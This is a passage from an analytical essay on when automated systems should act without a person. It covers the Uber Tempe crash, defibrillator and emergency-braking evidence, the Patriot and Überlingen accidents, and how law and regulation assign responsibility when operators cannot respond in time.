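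They accept an uncertainty of one in 100,000 if a driver is supervising and one in a million if not. The looser limit is safe only if the driver actually supervises. Burton (2022) notes in *Safety assurance under uncertainty* that such estimates cover only uncertainty that statistics can describe. If a system does not detect that its knowledge is incomplete, something outside the system has to catch the error.

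### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
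|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

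The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she had been walking steadily towards the car's lane.

The changing labels showed that the classification was uncertain, but the software treated each label as correct until the next one replaced it. Better calibration of each label would not have been enough, because the software only had to detect that something was moving into the car's path.

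The car was about 107 metres away when it detected her, and was travelling at 44 mph, or 19.8 metres per second. At 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software permitted, it had to start braking within about four seconds to stop before reaching her. The software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The car then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake fully only if that could still prevent the collision. Full braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The impact came 0.2 seconds later, at 39 mph. Full braking from the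 start of the delay would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph if the brakes had taken hold immediately.

The last safeguard was the operator, who was supposed to watch the road with her hands and foot near the controls. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

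Volvo had also fitted the car with a simpler safeguard, automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Uber later made the Volvo system available during automated driving. It also changed its own software to keep an object's history when the object's label changes, and to brake even when braking can only reduce the severity of an impact.

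### Defibrillators

Medicine has better evidence that a machine can decide without an expert. In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can restore its rhythm. The chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10% with each minute of delay if nobody gives chest compressions, so a cardiologist who arrives after ten minutes is usually too late. An automated external defibrillator, of the kind found in airports, analyses the heart rhythm through pads on the chest and decides whether to allow a shock. On most models the rescuer still presses the button, but only has to check that nobody is touching the patient and doesn't have to judge the rhythm.

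In 1997 the American Heart Association recommended that automated external defibrillators detect more than 90% of cases of clear ventricular fibrillation. It also recommended that they withhold a shock in more than 99% of cases with a normal rhythm and more than 95% of cases with no electrical activity. The requirements are stricter about unnecessary shocks than about missed ones because an untrained rescuer has no way of noticing that a shock is unnecessary.

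Page and colleagues reported in 2000 on 200 uses of automated defibrillators by American Airlines. Among the 185 patients with heart recordings, the devices advised a shock for all 14 who were in ventricular fibrillation and for none of the other 171. Fourteen cases are too few to show that the devices rarely miss ventricular fibrillation, since a device that detected only 81% of cases would still get all 14 right about one time in 20. The evidence that they avoid false shocks is stronger because it comes from many more patients.

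A larger trial, published in 2004, measured whether the devices save lives. Researchers trained volunteers in nearly 1,000 places, such as shopping centres and apartment blocks, and gave defibrillators to a random half. Thirty people survived a cardiac arrest where volunteers had a defibrillator, and 15 where they had learned only chest compressions and rescue breathing. The volunteers gave no inappropriate shocks. The trial compared the machine's judgement with no expert judgement, which is also the choice in most emergencies of this kind.

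Implanted defibrillators decide entirely by themselves, and they sometimes treat a fast but harmless rhythm. The MADIT-RIT trial, which Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested whether they should wait longer. It randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years:

| Setting | Wait at 170–199 beats per minute | Wait at 200–249 | Wait at 250 or more | Patients wrongly treated | Deaths |
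|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5% | 4.3% |

Setting the device to wait longer (the delayed setting) or to ignore slower rhythms (the high-rate setting) prevented most wrong treatments without raising the death rate. Deaths were about half as common with the high-rate setting as with the conventional one. The difference between the delayed and conventional settings could more easily be due to chance, since those groups had only 21 and 34 deaths. Justified treatments also fell, which suggests that many dangerous-looking rhythms stop by themselves if the device waits.

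Like these waits, Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent action on a false alarm. The heart patients could usually tolerate 12 seconds of a fast rhythm, and the extra heartbeats gave the device more information. In Tempe, the delay used up nearly all the time left. The trial also set the shortest waits for the fastest rhythms, while Uber's delay was the same however close the hazard was.

### Automatic emergency braking

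Automatic emergency braking provides the most direct comparison between warning a driver and acting for the driver. In a 2017 paper, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes. Cars that only warned the driver had 27% fewer rear-end collisions than the same models without the warning, and cars that also braked by themselves had 50% fewer. Drivers in both groups received a warning, so much of the difference probably comes from cases in which the driver responded too late or not at all.

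Later results are similar. In January 2025, a partnership between the US government and carmakers reported a 49% reduction in rear-end collisions overall. The reduction was 46% for cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those of 2021 to 2023. Pedestrians are harder to detect, and the partnership found a reduction of only 9% in frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles. A 2022 study by Cicchino found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no measurable benefit on unlit roads at night. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested also performed poorly at night.

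These systems also brake when they shouldn't. In 2024 NHTSA was investigating nearly three million Hondas after reports of braking for no apparent reason, which included 47 crashes and 93 injuries. Studies of all rear-end impacts include such crashes, but they usually count only the car that runs into another. If a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, the crash may therefore be recorded against the car behind instead of the one that braked. The benefit is still large, but the published percentages may overstate it somewhat.

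A collision on 23 January 2026 raises the question of what a human driver would have done. A Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, as she ran across the road between stopped cars near her school. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), confirms that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but gives no impact speed. A remote agent played no part in the braking and called the emergency services afterwards.

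Waymo says that its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference would matter a great deal. But the 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, which the company describes as peer-reviewed, not from an independent investigation.

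The comparison also assumes that the human driver would have been going at the same speed. Braking from 17 mph to 6 takes the same distance as braking from 15.9 mph to a stop, so if the car had started braking at the same point from 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. The car was about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, in a school zone with a limit of 25. A cautious driver might have stayed at 15 with children getting out of cars on the other side of the road. The car may therefore have chosen a worse speed than a person would have, even though it may well have reacted better. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars behave near schools, including their speed.

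### The Patriot missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Patriot tracks incoming missiles and aircraft by radar, classifies them, and recommends or carries out an attack. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

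The British inquiry into the first case found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the rules for this classification were too broad. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself by radio as friendly was probably not working. The battery also lacked its normal communications with headquarters, which could have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

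Having a person involved in the decision made no difference, because everything the crew knew came from the system that was wrong. Petrov, by contrast, could compare his satellite data with ground radar, and he had his own reasons for doubt.

The Patriot was designed for skies full of enemy missiles, but during the main fighting coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Suppose, as an invented rate, that the system misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. It would then raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. The US Defense Science Board made the same point in 2005, writing that with so many flights even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

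### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which measures the distance to nearby aircraft and receives their altitude by radio. If a collision is likely, the two systems coordinate to give the pilots opposite instructions to carry out, one to climb and the other to descend.

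A single air traffic controller in Zurich was working at two consoles while his colleague rested. Maintenance had taken the main telephone lines out of service and disabled a visual warning that would have shown him the conflict. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him. He noticed it 43 seconds before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a command to climb to the same crew and a command to descend to the DHL crew. The DHL pilots followed TCAS, the Russian pilots followed the controller, and both aircraft descended. The controller did not know about the TCAS commands, and he repeated his instruction.

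The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's instruction was late, but it would probably have worked too if the DHL aircraft had stayed level. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. The crews had too little time to work out which to trust, and the rules were unclear about which took priority. The Russian airline's manual gave great weight to air traffic control.

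In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says the opposite. This is partly because TCAS updates about once a second, while the controller's radar took several seconds, and partly because the other crew is relying on the same rule. A person who overrides TCAS may be right about the traffic and still cause a collision. Engineers later changed the software to reverse its instructions more reliably if one aircraft does the opposite of what TCAS instructed. Some newer Airbus aircraft can also fly the manoeuvre automatically.

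### What separates the successes from the failures

The cases differ in how much the machine has to judge, whether anything independent checks it, and what happens if it acts wrongly:

| System | What it has to judge | Independent check | Result of a false action |
|---|---|---|---|
| External defibrillator | Whether a heart rhythm needs a shock | The rescuer finds the patient unresponsive | Usually little further harm |
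| Emergency braking | Whether a collision is imminent | Often radar and camera together | A sudden stop, which the driver can end |
| TCAS | Whether two aircraft will come too close | Each aircraft measures the distance itself | A short climb or descent |
| Patriot | Whether a radar track is an enemy | A radio signal, which failed in the Tornado's case | Deaths, with no way to undo them |

A narrow task helps because engineers can test it thoroughly, but it isn't sufficient. MCAS had a very narrow task but relied on one sensor. Cameras and radar can check each other because fog affects them differently, whereas ten pictures from one dirty camera repeat the same mistake. A person can also provide the check. A defibrillator analyses only people whom a rescuer has already found unconscious, which removes most of the healthy hearts it might misread. The F-16's ground-collision system gets a similar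 benefit from acting only when a crash is imminent.

The cost of a false action determines how sure the machine needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm from failing to act on a real danger, and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

If hitting a person is 99 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily on an empty road, the car should brake whenever the probability of a person is above 1%. It should then brake whether the true chance is 60% or 90%, so even a poorly calibrated estimate is good enough. If a wrong shot is as bad as a missed missile, the threshold is 50%, and an error of the same size can reverse the decision. The Waymo car in Austin could wait with almost no harm, so its threshold for staying put was close to zero.

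*F* is lower for an action that can be undone. A car therefore needs less confidence to start braking gently than to make an emergency stop. Pilots can likewise return to their original altitude after a false TCAS warning. The correction has to last, though, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose back down after pilots had corrected it.

For the driver with 2.5 seconds and a lorry close behind, an unnecessary stop might do 30 units of harm instead of 1, which raises the threshold for stopping from 1% to 23%. A sensor that detects whether the lorry is there may then improve the car's decision more than a better estimate of what lies ahead.

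## Who is answerable when no person could have acted in time

Suppose the car in that example stops for a cardboard box and the lorry behind runs into it. Somebody may die because of a decision that no person made, and relatives, police and courts will ask who is answerable. Some people conclude that a machine should never make such decisions, even where it would decide better than a person would.

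In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. He thought nobody could do so for an autonomous weapon, because its programmers may have warned the army about its limits, the commander cannot predict what it will do, and the weapon itself cannot be punished. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

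The argument is also practical, because people may take more care over a decision if they know they will have to explain it. But this makes a system safer only if more care would change the outcome. The threat of prison cannot make a driver with 0.8 seconds to respond move a foot any faster. Convicting that driver would give the victim's relatives someone to blame, but it would not explain why the car alerted the driver so late.

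### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a driver to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. American rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft, although the autopilot controls most of a typical flight. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when something goes wrong. If the pilot then fails, no certified part has malfunctioned, and pilot error is the only explanation left. The specified time therefore also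 determines who is blamed, even if few pilots could have responded well within it.

Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a newspaper headline blamed "human error". The operators had cut back the cooling water, but they had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Workers had also left valves closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed this. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, yet wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without "human failures".

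Operators do not always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is known to have given six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to know that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients' reports of pain. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the public looked for a culprit before any investigation was complete.

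Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. An operator who is a convenient target for blame can also have made a serious mistake. Air France 447, one of her cases, fits her idea only partly, because she accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover from the stall.

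### The Tempe prosecution

The case of Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, is difficult for the same reason. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News.

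In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that an accident was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Her lawyers also said that she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on a second phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

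The car's alert came too late for anyone to use. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road throughout, with or without an alert, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, so this was not a case where no person could have acted. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the main cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

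Uber had made the car depend on the safety driver's attention by disabling Volvo's emergency braking and leaving her to watch alone. Vigilance experiments had shown decades earlier that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. The criminal case dealt only with her negligence, which was real but was also the kind of failure Uber should have expected and planned for.

There is little sign that the prosecution made automated cars safer. Uber had made its safety changes long before the plea, and by 2023 it had sold its self-driving division. The case may have persuaded other test drivers to put their phones away, but nobody appears to have measured this. In 2018 a test driver could already be charged over a fatal crash, and that possibility did not stop Vasquez from looking away from the road.

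Civil courts can divide responsibility. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had looked away from the road to find a dropped phone. The jury held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, finding that the system's design had contributed to the crash.

### What the rules say about a slow or absent person

Current rules in Europe and the United States differ in how far they prepare for an operator who doesn't respond:

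| Rule | If the person is slow or absent | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Sets no response time, but requires a way to stop the system safely | The provider and the company using the system |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The car must allow enough time and cope if nobody takes over | The company behind the system, joined by the person once the time runs out |
| Draft UN regulation | The car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" | The manufacturer |
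| California's 2026 rules | A driverless car must reach a minimal risk condition | The manufacturer, or a remote driver while driving |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The weapon must stop or ask again if it can't keep within set limits | Commanders and operators |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to design them so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". Providers must also make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But the article does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to act, or what happens if nobody is watching. A regulator could argue that a person who is always too late does not oversee anything "effectively", but a provider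 might argue that having a stop button is enough to comply, even if nobody can reach it in time.

The company that uses the system must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's fines apply to companies that break these duties, not to an employee who intervenes too late. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU legislation, so it leaves out many of the systems that give a person the least time to act.

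The UK Automated Vehicles Act is much more precise about time. A car does not count as driving autonomously if somebody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving", so a company could not get approval for a self-driving car that depended on an operator like Vasquez. The person in the driver's seat while an approved system drives is the "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives but can still be prosecuted for matters such as being drunk.

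If the car needs the user-in-charge to drive, it issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request. The transition period must be long enough for the person to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely until the period ends, and deal safely with the situation if nobody takes over. But the immunity ends with the transition period, so a person who ignored the demand can be liable as a driver again. A car without a user-in-charge needs a licensed company that detects and responds to problems during the journey. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

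### The unfinished UN regulation

The UN rules that a forum approved in June 2026 consist of two parallel texts. One is a global technical regulation that countries write into their own laws. The other, draft UN Regulation No. 185, would let one country's approval of a vehicle count in others. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the parties to the agreement covering the draft regulation six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the draft will take effect at the end of January 2027.

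According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. A system that needs one must check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is there or responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state, and the manufacturer must show that the car can do this.

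According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety argument and its monitoring of cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests. A regulator therefore has to judge whether the manufacturer's assumptions about response times are realistic. Civil and criminal liability for a crash remain matters of national law, even if the system was approved.

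### California's remote staff

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026 that distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant only advises the car, for example when it meets "a situation it cannot manage" (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

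The California DMV first proposed that each remote assistant should have an individual permit, as a remote driver does. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped the idea because an assistant is not responsible for driving or for the fallback. Under this reasoning, an assistant who wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals would not count as the car's driver, and the duty to drive safely would stay with the manufacturer's system. Assistants still need training and a driving licence, which can be foreign.

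Test drivers get no such relief. They must monitor the road, the vehicle and the software, and be able to take over immediately whenever safety requires it. California has therefore kept the duty Vasquez failed to perform, at least for tests with a driver on board.

The only firm response time is for emergency crews. Since July 2026, a company must answer their calls within 30 seconds, and it must direct its cars to leave an area within two minutes if officials close it. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The 30-second limit does not apply to requests for help sent by the cars. The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) found that companies still choose their own limits for network delay.

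When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can now issue a notice to the manufacturer. But the Assembly's staff point out that the notice carries no set penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do with it. The DMV can take stronger measures, such as reducing a company's fleet or restricting where and when it operates. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet.

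Companies must also report "immobilizations", which the Assembly's summary defines as stops after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. Most of Waymo's long stops during the blackout would apparently not count, even if a car had blocked an ambulance for several minutes, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

### Human judgement over weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the US government told a UN meeting that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that human judgment does not always mean manual control.

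Commanders can therefore use their judgement before the time budget begins by deciding where, for how long and against what a weapon may act. If the weapon can't finish an attack within those limits, it must break off or ask the operator again. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its data link, it may not select new targets by itself. The directive also exempts from extra review by senior officials some supervised systems that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Aegis's automatic mode is the kind of defence this exemption is meant for.

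Responsibility stays with the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon, and they must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. This partly answers Sparrow, because a commander who switches on an automatic defence can answer for that choice. The argument is weaker if the commander could not have known how the weapon would behave. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, for example, relied on classification rules that it had not written.

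### Making companies answer for the time budget

A company that determines how long a person has to respond, by choosing a car's sensors and speed or the number of remote staff, could also be answerable for what happens when that time is too short. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended something close to this in 2022, and the UK Act largely follows their recommendations.

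The argument is strongest where the number of individual failures is predictable. In the earlier log-normal example, 23% of drivers respond too late if they have only 2.5 seconds. A court that examines one such case will see a slow driver, but the company can know beforehand that about 230 out of 1,000 such requests will fail, though not which ones. If one late response in ten causes an injury that costs £100,000, the total is £2.3 million. Allowing four seconds reduces the share of late responses to 5% and the total cost to £0.5 million.

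These costs are invented, but they show how liability changes the company's incentive. A company that pays for the injuries should be willing to spend up to £1.8 million on better sensors, or to lose as much through slower journeys. If the drivers pay, the company saves money by leaving the time budget at 2.5 seconds.

People may take less care if somebody else is liable. If every driver in the example became a third slower, about 14% would respond too late with four seconds available, instead of 5%, which would cancel half of the improvement. Keeping some duty on the person is therefore reasonable, as the UK Act does by ending the immunity when the transition period runs out. But that duty is fair only if nearly everyone who is awake and fit to drive can respond within the period.

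Companies might also hand over control just before a crash to escape liability. In 2022, NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot had disengaged, on average, less than a second before impact. This may only mean that the software detected the danger late. Still, under a rule that held whoever had control at impact responsible, the driver would be liable. Federal crash reporting avoids this problem by including crashes in which the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

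It can also be hard to identify who in a company made the decision. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the "problem of many hands" and used the Therac-25 as an example because many programmers and managers had worked on it. Blame can then fall on another convenient person, further from the controls. US prosecutors charged only one person over the 737 MAX, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. No one has been tried in a criminal court over the assumption that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

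Courts can still hold the people who organised the work responsible. After the Überlingen collision, a man who had lost his wife and two children killed the air traffic controller on duty. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's employer of negligent homicide over his working conditions. Three received suspended prison sentences and one was fined. The controller had 43 seconds to act after he noticed the conflict, but managers had had months to plan night staffing and decide what to do when maintenance disabled the telephones.

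Heavier liability may also keep useful systems off the market. If Garmin had to pay whenever Autoland failed to save an aircraft, it might stop selling the system. A court could instead ask what would have happened without the system. That test would protect Garmin but not a robotaxi company that put 1,000 cars on the road with too few agents.

Applying any of these rules requires a record of when the software first registered uncertainty, when it requested help and how much time the person had to respond. The UN rules require cars to store data about safety-related events. Such records would help a court distinguish an inattentive operator from one who had no chance to act in time, although the company that holds the data may also be the defendant.

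Sometimes neither the operator nor the designer could reasonably have done better, for example when nobody knew about a hazard. British law already allows victims to be compensated in such cases without anyone being found at fault. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This would not satisfy Sparrow, who holds that some deaths require a person to answer for them, but blaming an operator who had no time to act would not satisfy him either.
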